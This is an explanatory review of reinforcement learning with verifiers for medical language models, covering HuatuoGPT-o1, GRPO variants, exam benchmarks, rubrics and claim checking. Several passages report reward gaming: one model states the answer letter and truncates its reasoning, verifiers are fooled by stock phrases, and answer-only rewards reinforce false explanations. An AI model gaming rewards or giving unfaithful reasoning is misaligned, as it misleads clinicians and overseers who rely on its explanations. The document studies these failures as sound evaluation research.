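# Does reinforcement learning with medical verifiers make language models more factually consistent?

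## What factual consistency means in medicine and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Most medical language models are general models that developers have adapted to clinical work, such as answering patients' questions or suggesting a diagnosis. Users want these models to be factually consistent as well as fluent. Factual consistency loosely means that a model's statements agree with medical knowledge and with the patient's record. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that predicting probable words does not guarantee that the output is true or even logical.

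Since late 2024, many developers have tried to improve medical models with reinforcement learning, in which a program or a second model scores the medical model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They usually report the result as a higher exam score, but a model can score higher on exams and still give false explanations.

### How the training works

HuatuoGPT-o1, a model from Shenzhen, was trained with both of the usual methods. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started from 40,000 exam problems, each with one reference answer. For half of them, they had GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, search for a line of reasoning that ended in the right answer. They then trained their own model to imitate the successful reasoning, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

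On the other half, the model wrote its own reasoning (its chain of thought) and an answer, and a verifier, again GPT-4o, compared the answer with the reference. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0. The training algorithm then adjusted the model to make high-reward responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. Many later projects use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several responses to the same question with one another.

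HuatuoGPT-o1 uses an answer-only reward, which requires the model to produce some reasoning but does not depend on what that reasoning contains. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a stricter verifier, which reads the whole chain of thought and returns 1 only if it contains no errors.

### Why medicine is harder to mark than mathematics

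A short program can check that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number, but no comparably simple rule can check that "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" are the same diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found exact matching impractical in medicine for this reason, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) warns that it rejects correct answers phrased as synonyms or abbreviations. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured the problem outside medicine. On a set of questions from mixed subjects, one widely used rule-based checker was right 98% of the time when it accepted an answer, but it recognized only 47% of the correct answers, far fewer than in mathematics. Medical answers vary in the same way, so a rule-based checker could plausibly miss many correct ones too.

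Multiple choice does not fully remove the difficulty. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models could choose the right option and still be marked wrong because of unexpected formatting. For open answers they used language models as judges, which handle synonyms well. But some of the newer judges had enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers. This helps if the judge is right, but it means that the score no longer depends only on the answer key.

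The answer key can also go out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected systematic reviews from Cochrane, which pools the evidence on medical questions and updates its reviews as trials come in. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict changed on 512. In 2011, for example, there was not enough evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeat urinary infections in children; by 2019 the review found that they may help, though the benefit may be small. The eight models in the study, released between 2023 and early 2025, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the changed questions. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would give the outdated one about a third of the time, so those percentages are weak evidence that the models had memorized outdated findings. Their explanations, which often cited decade-old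 reviews, are better evidence. The changes in the verdicts matter more for training, because a verifier with a 2011 key would have rewarded the 2011 answer.

### Four properties and one example

The remaining difficulty is questions with several defensible answers. One of them, which also shows how many different things people mean by "factual", asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that travelers get at altitude. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints it from *MedMCQA* (2022), a collection of 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem, and the answer key lists acetazolamide.

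Suppose a model correctly answers "acetazolamide" but wrongly explains that the drug works by blocking beta receptors, through which adrenaline speeds up the heart. Acetazolamide actually inhibits carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps turn carbon dioxide and water into acid and bicarbonate. According to *High-altitude medicine*, the kidneys then reabsorb less bicarbonate, the blood becomes more acidic, and the acidity stimulates the breathing center in the brainstem. The traveler breathes more and takes in more oxygen. Hackett and Shlim write in *High-Altitude Travel and Altitude Illness*, a chapter of the travel medicine handbook from the CDC, a US health agency, that with the drug, breathing adjusts in one day instead of three to five.

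| Property | What it requires | Mark for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | The answer matches the reference | Correct |
| Factual correctness | Each statement agrees with established medical knowledge | One statement true, one false |
| Grounding | A patient record or source supports each statement | No mark until someone specifies the source |
| Reasoning faithfulness | The written reasoning reflects what determined the answer | Unknown from the text alone |

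Deciding which answer is "correct" takes judgment here, because dexamethasone also prevents acute mountain sickness. Hackett and Shlim list a preventive dose of it, although they prefer acetazolamide for people who are still climbing. Ibuprofen also helps, but slightly less. *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia* cites 2024 guidelines that make acetazolamide the first choice for travelers at moderate or high risk, so the key gives the best answer but not the only correct one. If the four options were removed, as Chen and colleagues did to make their exam items open-ended, a verifier with this key would have to reject "ibuprofen", even though it works. Chen and colleagues tried to filter out such ambiguous questions beforehand.

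Factual correctness and grounding often agree. If the model were given the CDC chapter, the claim about prevention would be both true and grounded, and the claim about beta receptors would be neither. But if a colleague had mistakenly listed acetazolamide as a beta blocker in a patient's chart, the false claim would be grounded in that chart. A claim can also be true but ungrounded, as when a patient does take 125 mg twice a day but the record doesn't mention it. The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction, since *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates.

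Reasoning faithfulness is whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, regardless of whether the explanation is medically correct. The model may have answered "acetazolamide" only because the word appeared next to "mountain sickness" in thousands of exam questions. Its explanation about beta receptors would then be unfaithful, and so would a correct account of carbonic anhydrase. Or the model may have confused acetazolamide with a beta blocker and reached its answer through that confusion. The false explanation would then be faithful, and it would be the most useful part of the reply because it would alert a doctor to the confusion.

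A model is interpretable only if its explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how it reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge trusts a program's stated grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. A physician reading a model's tidy differential diagnosis is in much the same position. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure it by degree, which seems right for large, opaque language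 models.

The effect of training depends on which property the verifier scores. An answer-only reward gives the acetazolamide reply full marks, so training reinforces the reasoning that produced it, including the false claim about beta receptors. A verifier that checks the whole chain of reasoning for errors, as in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification*, should return 0 for the same reply.

### Exam benchmarks

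A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The most familiar medical benchmark is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) built from professional board exam questions, 12,723 of them in English, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Their best system got 36.7% of the English test questions right. By March 2026, several leading models had scored above 92%, according to results cited in *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026). Scores that high leave little room to distinguish between good training methods.

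Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder exam, *MedXpertQA*. They collected 37,543 questions, many from American specialty boards, and removed those that were too easy for people or for existing models. They also raised the number of options to ten in the text-only part and had licensed physicians review the remaining 4,460 questions. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models for their May 2026 report, but many were small, and stronger models have come out since. The average score was about 24% on MedXpertQA, against 66% on MedMCQA and 78% on MedQA.

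*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) pairs a research question with the abstract of the paper that studied it, minus the conclusion, and the model has to answer yes, no or maybe. Because the model has a source to work from, this comes closest to testing grounding, but the usual score counts only the one-word answer.

None of these exams grades the explanation, so the beta-receptor reply would get full marks on MedMCQA, as would a lucky guess. Warner and colleagues also found that the order of the options affects models' answers, especially those of small models, so part of an exam score reflects something other than medical knowledge.

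### Physician-written rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a checklist for each conversation instead of an answer key. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped develop it. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that add or subtract points, and GPT-4.1 is the grader. The grader's agreement with physicians was 0.709, where 1 is perfect, which is close to physicians' agreement with each other.

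That is a modest standard, because the physicians disagree a good deal. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases in the benchmark's validation data had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements are one against one, with no majority. The choice of grading model also affects scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used its own grader to regrade an OpenAI model, whose score fell by 6.4 points on one set of criteria and rose on others. The paper concludes that no constant correction would make its scores comparable with published ones.

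A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of. Unless a physician had foreseen the mistake about beta receptors, the model would lose no points for it. Zhao and colleagues found this problem with 282 real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families. OpenAI's o3 earned the highest rubric score of 22 models, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than other GPT models. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to guidelines or to the hierarchy of medical evidence, so a high-scoring response contains what physicians wanted to see, which may not be what the best trials support.

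In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench. One of OpenAI's models scored 59.0 on it, compared with 43.7 for physicians' written responses, but the Becker's Physician Leadership article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI both built and ran the test.

### Claim checking

Claim checking goes after the false sentence directly. A language model cuts the response into atomic claims, each of which, in the definition that *VeriFact* (2025) uses, makes a single assertion and cannot be divided further. A second step compares every claim with a source. If the source is the patient's record, as in *VeriFact*, the result measures grounding; if it is the medical literature, the result approximates factual correctness. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual score:

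factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

The acetazolamide reply scores 0.5 because one of its two claims is supported. Adding three true claims about altitude would raise the score to 0.8 without correcting the error. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by counting responses with at least one false claim, although their measure penalizes long responses more. They flag a claim only if two judge models with web search both classify it as false. On 100 responses checked by hand, this procedure had a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%.

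Sorting medical claims into true and false is crude, and *MedFact* (2025) uses five labels, among them "partially supported" and "uncertain". Some errors arise earlier, when claims are extracted from the text. Two doctors who reviewed extracted claims for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) judged them good overall, but the analysis found that extraction repeatedly dropped effect sizes and turned hedged findings into firm ones, a change that alters the medical claim, as when "may slightly reduce" becomes "reduces". Precision also ignores omissions, so a reply that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction can score 1.0. Nor does a perfect score show whether any of the claims influenced the answer.

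### Edit tests

To test reasoning faithfulness, researchers have to alter the chain of thought or the question and see whether the answer changes. In the mountain sickness item, Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still wrote about acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide.

A model may keep its answer even if it has read an edit to the question carefully, because the original answer is often still reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of Xu and colleagues' edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Xu and colleagues therefore also check whether the new word appears in the model's reasoning. A changed answer is ambiguous too, since a model that picks at random changes its answer often. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies models that read medical images, therefore determines beforehand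 which answer the edited reasoning implies and counts only switches to that answer.

To apply this test to the acetazolamide reply, a researcher would rewrite the explanation so that it clearly pointed to diltiazem, then let the model finish. If the model still answered acetazolamide, it probably had not needed the written reasoning to reach that answer, though it could also have detected the contradiction and solved the question again. A switch to diltiazem would show that the text can change the answer, but not that the text is true, because a model that faithfully follows its written reasoning will follow a false premise about beta receptors just as readily.

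## Turning medical exam questions into problems a verifier can mark

Medical exams are a convenient source of questions for a verifier because they come with answer keys. In December 2024 Chen and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-o1 on such questions, and to their knowledge they were the first to train a medical model this way. They started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA and ended up with about 40,000 open-ended questions.

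### Removing the options

Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, and training would reward those guesses. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions without their options. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of these is not a symptom of measles?", which have many correct answers without the options.

They first discarded short questions and any question that three small models all answered correctly, since those probably needed little reasoning. Next they excluded questions that asked for an incorrect option or had several right answers. GPT-4o then screened out questions that were too simple, ambiguous or impossible to rewrite. It turned each remaining question into an open-ended one and wrote a short reference answer.

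One of these questions describes a 30-year-old woman with chills, fever and jaundice who recently traveled to India. She has malaria, and the exam's options for its most severe complication were heart block, facial paralysis, cerebral edema (swelling of the brain) and aplastic crisis. Cerebral edema is clearly the best of the four, and it became the reference answer. Without the options, a doctor might well answer "cerebral malaria", a severe form of the disease in which the brain can swell. A verifier then has to determine whether the two answers match.

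A stricter screen might have removed this question. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) kept 944 of 4,958 Arabic exam questions (19%) after researchers reviewed every screening decision by hand. The rest did not work without their answer options. Chen and colleagues kept about 21%, but they also removed easy and short questions, so their screen for suitability alone must have passed an even larger share, although English exam questions may simply be easier to convert.

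The difficulty filter also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because models that answer correctly don't match the key and the question looks hard. GPT-4o may have caught some of these questions, but its instructions were to look for ambiguity, not wrong keys.

### Searching until the answer is right

GPT-4o produced the fine-tuning examples by working through half of the questions, and a separate GPT-4o prompt verified its answers. When the verifier rejected an answer, the program randomly picked one of four instructions: try a new approach, go back to an earlier step, check the current reasoning, or correct it. Each search allowed an initial answer and up to three revisions, and GPT-4o could run up to three searches per question, for a maximum of twelve answers.

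*Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports that 62% of the resulting examples needed no revision, 19% needed one, 12% needed two and 7% needed three. About 4% of the questions were dropped after every allowed attempt failed.

One example in the paper uses all three revisions. The patient is a 51-year-old man with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, and the reference answer is a chronic, abnormally fast heart rhythm. GPT-4o's first answer is alcohol, its second is poor blood supply to the heart, and its third is alcohol again, although the case never mentions drinking. Its fourth answer is the fast rhythm, so the search stops.

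The fourth answer fits the patient's heart tracing, so the reasoning behind it may be sound, but the search would have kept that reasoning even if it weren't. A model that guessed among four plausible causes, ruling one out after each rejection, would always reach the right one by the fourth answer, and it could write a persuasive argument for each guess. Searching until the answer is right can therefore keep reasoning that the model made up to fit the answer.

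The prompts also put pressure on GPT-4o to abandon rejected answers. After a rejection, the next prompt said that someone had "manually reviewed the reasoning" and found the conclusion false, although the verdict came from the verifier. It also required GPT-4o's own written check to agree. This does little harm when the reference answer is right, but when it is wrong, GPT-4o may give the correct diagnosis, be told to reject it, and continue until it has argued for the wrong one.

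After a successful search, GPT-4o rewrote the whole record as a single train of thought, with words such as "hmm" and "wait". In the heart failure example, the verifier's first rejection became "But wait — let's pause and re-evaluate this." The student model learned to express doubt at points where a verifier with the answer key had rejected an answer during the search, but no such verifier is available for a real patient's case.

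The rewriting prompt also asked GPT-4o to make the reasoning richer and more detailed, and a further prompt then asked it to write the closing response for the user. Both steps came after the last check, so any false statement GPT-4o added went into the training data. The answer could also change. In the paper's illustration of the malaria question, the answer is cerebral edema in the rewritten reasoning but cerebral malaria in the closing response.

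### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on about 20,000 of these examples. One had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other 70 billion. They then used the other half of the questions for reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = mark − 0.03 × distance from the fine-tuned model

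The mark was 1, 0.1 or 0. Wrong answers earned 0.1, which encouraged the policy to keep reasoning before it answered, even on questions it could not solve. The distance term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. It discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well.

The training algorithm was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower, and it limits the size of each update. Chen and colleagues also tested RLOO and DPO, but PPO had the best average score. They did not test GRPO, which saves memory by omitting the value model.

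As training went on, rewards rose and responses grew longer. Chen and colleagues think the model was reasoning more deeply. After a certain number of steps, however, performance fell, and the model often produced garbled text or responses that never ended. The researchers had a limited number of questions and did not try to scale up the training.

In principle, reinforcement learning could also remove false claims that the model picked up from GPT-4o's examples. But a reward based only on the final answer does little to discourage these claims unless they lead to wrong answers. In a small experiment by the same group, even directly rewarding the model for rejecting a false claim was not enough. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and had the example responses name it as the most powerful medicine of 2026. The reward was 0.5 for repeating this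 and 1 for recognizing that the drug was fictitious. A model trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning got stuck at 0.5. The experiment used a single artificial question, so it shows only that this can happen. The group has since dropped the separate fine-tuning stage, and now builds on GRPO and uses HealthBench as its main test.

### What the verifier could see, and how often it was right

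The verifier's prompt contained the policy's closing response and the reference answer, but neither the question nor the chain of thought. A diagram in the 2025 paper labels this step "Verify whether the reasoning is correct", but the step compares only the answers. The closing response can include a short explanation, but the prompt contains no instruction for GPT-4o to check it, and the reference contains nothing to check it against.

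Leaving out the question also makes it harder to grade good alternative answers fairly. If the reference answer is "acetazolamide" and the policy outputs "ibuprofen", GPT-4o has no indication that the question was about mountain sickness unless the response mentions it.

To measure the verifier's accuracy, Chen and colleagues marked 200 cases by hand and compared their marks with the verifier's. They also tested exact matching, in which a program searches the response for the reference answer.

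| Verifier | Accuracy during the search | Accuracy during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Exact matching | 70.5% | 74.5% |

The half-percentages imply 200 cases in each stage, so GPT-4o made 7 mistakes in the first and 11 in the second. With so few cases, its true accuracy in the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 97%. The gap between GPT-4o and exact matching is far too large to be chance. Exact matching misses synonyms, and it can also accept a response that mentions the reference answer only to rule it out.

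Chen and colleagues do not say whether physicians did the hand-marking, which matters for borderline cases such as cerebral malaria. They also do not separate false positives from false negatives, so the 94.5% figure could describe a verifier that mostly errs by accepting wrong answers or one that mostly errs by rejecting right ones, and the two can affect training differently. The hand-marking presumably took the reference answers as given, so a verifier that rejected a correct diagnosis because the reference answer was wrong would still have counted as accurate.

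### The gains on exams

Both models improved in both stages of training. The scores below, from the December 2024 paper, are averages over seven tests.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| 70 billion parameters | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.4 |

Chen and colleagues reported somewhat higher final scores in the published version, 64.4 and 74.6. The smaller model gained more in both versions. Fine-tuning did little for the larger model on average. In the 2024 results, it lowered that model's MedMCQA score from 72.5 to 70.1, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 73.6.

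Some of the tests in the average showed much larger gains than others. Besides MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, the average includes two subject areas each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are difficult exams that cover many fields. Almost half of the smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning came from the two GPQA areas, genetics and molecular biology, which have few questions and little to do with treating patients. The gain was 3.6 points on MedQA and 1.5 points on PubMedQA, which comes closest of these tests to measuring grounding.

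When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on half of the 40,000 questions, it scored 69.0 on MedQA. Fine-tuning on all of them raised the score only to 69.6, while using the second half for reinforcement learning instead raised it to 72.6. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning helped more than extra fine-tuning would have, at least on exam scores.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to long reasoning in which the model corrects itself. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points for a model that had learned such reasoning, 2.6 for one that had learned to reason briefly, and 1.1 for one that answered directly. But the first model's responses averaged 712 tokens (word fragments), against 281 and 82 for the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-correction from that of length. Most of the MedQA gain from fine-tuning also didn't depend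 on written reasoning. Training the model to imitate only GPT-4o's closing responses raised its score from 58.7 to 65.2, and adding the long chains of thought raised it to 69.0.

All of these scores count correct final answers. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the statements in the reasoning were true, whether the details of the case supported them, or whether the reasoning determined the answer. They warn that the model may hallucinate and is not suitable for clinical use. They also produced the exam results themselves, using models that had trained on questions from the training sets of two of the seven tests. *G3PO* (2026), which introduces a competing training method, found HuatuoGPT-o1 competitive on only one of four medical benchmarks.

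### Three kinds of answer marker

Developers can reward correct answers without using GPT-4o, either by keeping the multiple-choice format and matching the option letter or by training their own small verifier.

| Marker | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter matching | Almost nothing | Rewards lucky guesses and misses badly formatted answers |
| Prompted general model | One model call per response | Accepts wrong answers |
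| Small trained verifier | Labeled examples, then some computing power during training | Rejects right answers in unfamiliar wording |

Option-letter matching works better than its simplicity suggests. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) introduced AlphaMed, which was trained on multiple-choice questions alone, with no examples of reasoning from a stronger model. It outscored models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was the best of the specialized medical models in the *G3PO* comparison. Chen and colleagues call simple multiple-choice training ineffective because it raised their smaller model's MedQA score only from 58.7 to 60.0. That result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, because they had the model imitate the correct option, whereas AlphaMed could try out its own reasoning and learn from the result.

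The main drawback is that a letter reveals little about how the model chose it. In *Med-RLVR* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters learned to give the correct letter at the start of its reasoning and cut the rest short, with no loss of reward.

Free-text answers are harder to match than multiple-choice letters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by rule-based programs were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces such errors mainly to answers in ordinary language, which is how doctors state a diagnosis.

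A prompted general model handles synonyms much better, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. GPT-4o accepted, on average, 14.6% of responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. These figures come from outside medicine, and comparing a diagnosis with a short reference may be easier, as the 94.5% accuracy of HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier suggests.

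Cost is the other problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's fees make their work expensive to reproduce. The fees grow with every response that needs marking, and GRPO needs several responses to each question.

They therefore also trained a verifier with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 marked examples. It was right about 94% of the time in the search stage and 91% in reinforcement learning, slightly below GPT-4o. The group, which publishes its models under the name FreedomIntelligence, also offers a version with 3 billion parameters. Its released training script uses this smaller verifier and runs on a single machine with eight graphics processors, with no fee per mark. The accuracy figures above are for the larger verifier.

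Trained verifiers are usually more accurate than general models, according to Gupta and Joshi, but they fail to recognize valid variants of an answer. In one test, a mathematics verifier accepted only 2% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A medical verifier could plausibly reject a correct answer because it uses a rare synonym or gives a more specific diagnosis than the reference.

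A verifier's design also affects how easily it can be fooled. Some verifiers write out a verdict, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, simple tricks fooled these in up to 77.9% of cases. Classifiers, which only output a probability that the answer is right, resisted the tricks well. The FreedomIntelligence verifier is a classifier, so it may be harder to fool than its size suggests, though the study tested mathematics, not medicine.

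*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends simple rules when they accept nearly all correct answers and few wrong ones. Option letters meet this standard reasonably well if the model being trained sticks to the format. For other answers, the paper recommends combining rules with a verifier model that can accept correct answers the rules miss. The extra computation makes most sense for open questions, since *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong model as the verifier mattered most when answers were hard to check.

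## How GRPO changes a model, and what it gains on medical exams

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses the verifier's scores to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model on mathematics problems, and nothing in the algorithm is specific to medicine.

### Eight responses to one question

GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times, typically eight or sixteen. The verifier marks every response, and GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

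advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a policy answers the mountain sickness question eight times, and the verifier gives 1 for acetazolamide and 0 for anything else.

| Responses | Answer | Explanation | Reward | Advantage |
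|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Acetazolamide | Inhibits carbonic anhydrase (true) | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Acetazolamide | Blocks beta receptors (false) | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Digoxin or diltiazem | Various | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones get −1. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so it reinforces the false sentence about beta receptors as much as the true one about carbonic anhydrase. It can also discourage true statements. If one of the wrong responses described carbonic anhydrase correctly and then picked diltiazem, the correct description would also get −1.

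Whether a false claim becomes more common depends on which answers it accompanies. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 1 and 0, the update from one question is

update = standard deviation × (average push toward the right responses − average push toward the wrong ones)

In the example, the beta-receptor claim appears only alongside the right answer, so training makes it more common. If it also appeared in two of the wrong responses, the increases and decreases in its probability would roughly cancel.

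Lopsided groups produce larger advantages. If only one response in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. On a four-option question, that one right answer may well be a guess, since a model choosing at random would get at least one right in 90% of groups of eight. Much of this noise averages out over many questions, because the reasoning that came with a lucky guess will also come with wrong answers.

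### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rewards are the same, each equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The policy would therefore learn nothing from eight responses of "acetazolamide", even if all eight gave the false explanation, or from eight responses of "digoxin", which include no right answer to reinforce.

Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a large collection of mathematics problems. Unanimous groups are also common on medical exam questions. Before training AlphaMed, its developers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer every MedQA training question five times. *Beyond Distillation* reports that all five answers were right on 19% of the questions and all five were wrong on 43%. Random guessing among four options would give five wrong answers only 24% of the time, so on many questions the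 model must have favored a wrong answer (or the answer key was wrong). GRPO gets the least training signal from these questions, where a doctor would most want the model's answers to change.

### Limits on the update, and some variants

GRPO restrains each update in two ways. It compares a token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response, and it stops pushing once that ratio has moved a set distance, commonly 20%, in the intended direction. This is called clipping. GRPO also subtracts a drift penalty, much like the distance term in HuatuoGPT-o1's reward:

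objective = average of min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. β, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04, controls the strength of the penalty.

PPO, which was used to train HuatuoGPT-o1, clips in the same way, but its value model lets it give each token a different advantage. PPO could in principle give the sentence about beta receptors a lower advantage than the sentences around it, but only if that sentence made a right answer less likely. But *DeepSeekMath* notes that a value model is hard to train accurately when the only reward comes at the end.

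Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes two divisions from the original formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the first divides each response's update by its length. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as a wrong response of 100 tokens, and the policy drifts toward long wrong answers. The second divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

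Chen and colleagues took the growing length of HuatuoGPT-o1's responses as a sign of deeper reasoning. But they trained the model with PPO, and Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in every popular open-source version of PPO they examined, so the growth in length is weak evidence of deeper reasoning.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but discards unanimous groups and samples new questions until the batch is full. It also counts every token in the group equally, penalizes overlong responses, and drops the drift penalty. It raises the upper clipping limit to 28% because the usual limit holds back unlikely tokens but hardly restrains likely ones. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. Together, these changes to GRPO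 raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, and discarding unanimous groups accounted for 8 of the 20 points.

### What answer-only rewards gain on exams

AlphaMed has the most impressive results. To build it, a team led from Imperial College London started with the same two Llama models as HuatuoGPT-o1 and trained them on 19,178 multiple-choice questions, which included all of MedQA's training set and a sample of MedMCQA balanced by difficulty. The model answered each question eight times, and each response received a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter in the required format and 0 otherwise. Training took about one pass through the questions.

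| Test | 8 billion, before | 8 billion, after | 70 billion, before | 70 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

The average gain is 10.6 points for the smaller model and 8.7 for the larger. Both models gained least on PubMedQA, where grounding matters most. On MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question, the smaller model started barely above chance and still got almost four in five questions wrong after training.

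Some of the gain may come from writing out reasoning before the answer. *Beyond Distillation* lists scores for a Qwen model of similar size, which averaged 2.6 points higher when asked to reason step by step, with no further training. The paper lists no such comparison for the Llama models that AlphaMed started from.

In a pilot, the developers trained the smaller model on only 1,200 MedQA questions. Its average score rose by 8.2 points, from 50.8 to 59.0, about three quarters of the gain that the full set later produced. A model trained on 1,200 PubMedQA questions also improved on all six tests. A model can't learn much medicine from so few questions, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of knowledge it already had. Even a model trained on the easiest questions matched HuatuoGPT-o1 on several tests. The developers worry that scores so easy to raise may not reflect genuine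 reasoning. All six tests are also multiple-choice, the format AlphaMed was trained on.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm in *Open-Medical-R1* and found almost no gain. They trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on 500 MedQA questions with three responses to each. They chose the questions either at random or by using one of three models to select 400 hard questions and 100 easy ones, which produced four trained versions. On MMLU, a broad exam with some medical subjects, the untrained model scored 66.9% and the trained versions scored between 66.3% and 67.5%. All four did slightly worse than the untrained model on a Chinese exam. The best version improved most in medical genetics, professional medicine and high school biology, but it scored lower than the untrained model on the other three exams.

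This is a weak test of GRPO. If the policy gets a question right 10% of the time, its three responses are all right or all wrong in 73% of cases, and the model used to select the questions had failed most of them. Qiu and colleagues also ran everything on a single consumer graphics card and tested on general exams instead of MedQA. They did not see the model start to question its own reasoning during training, which developers of mathematics models had reported as an "aha moment".

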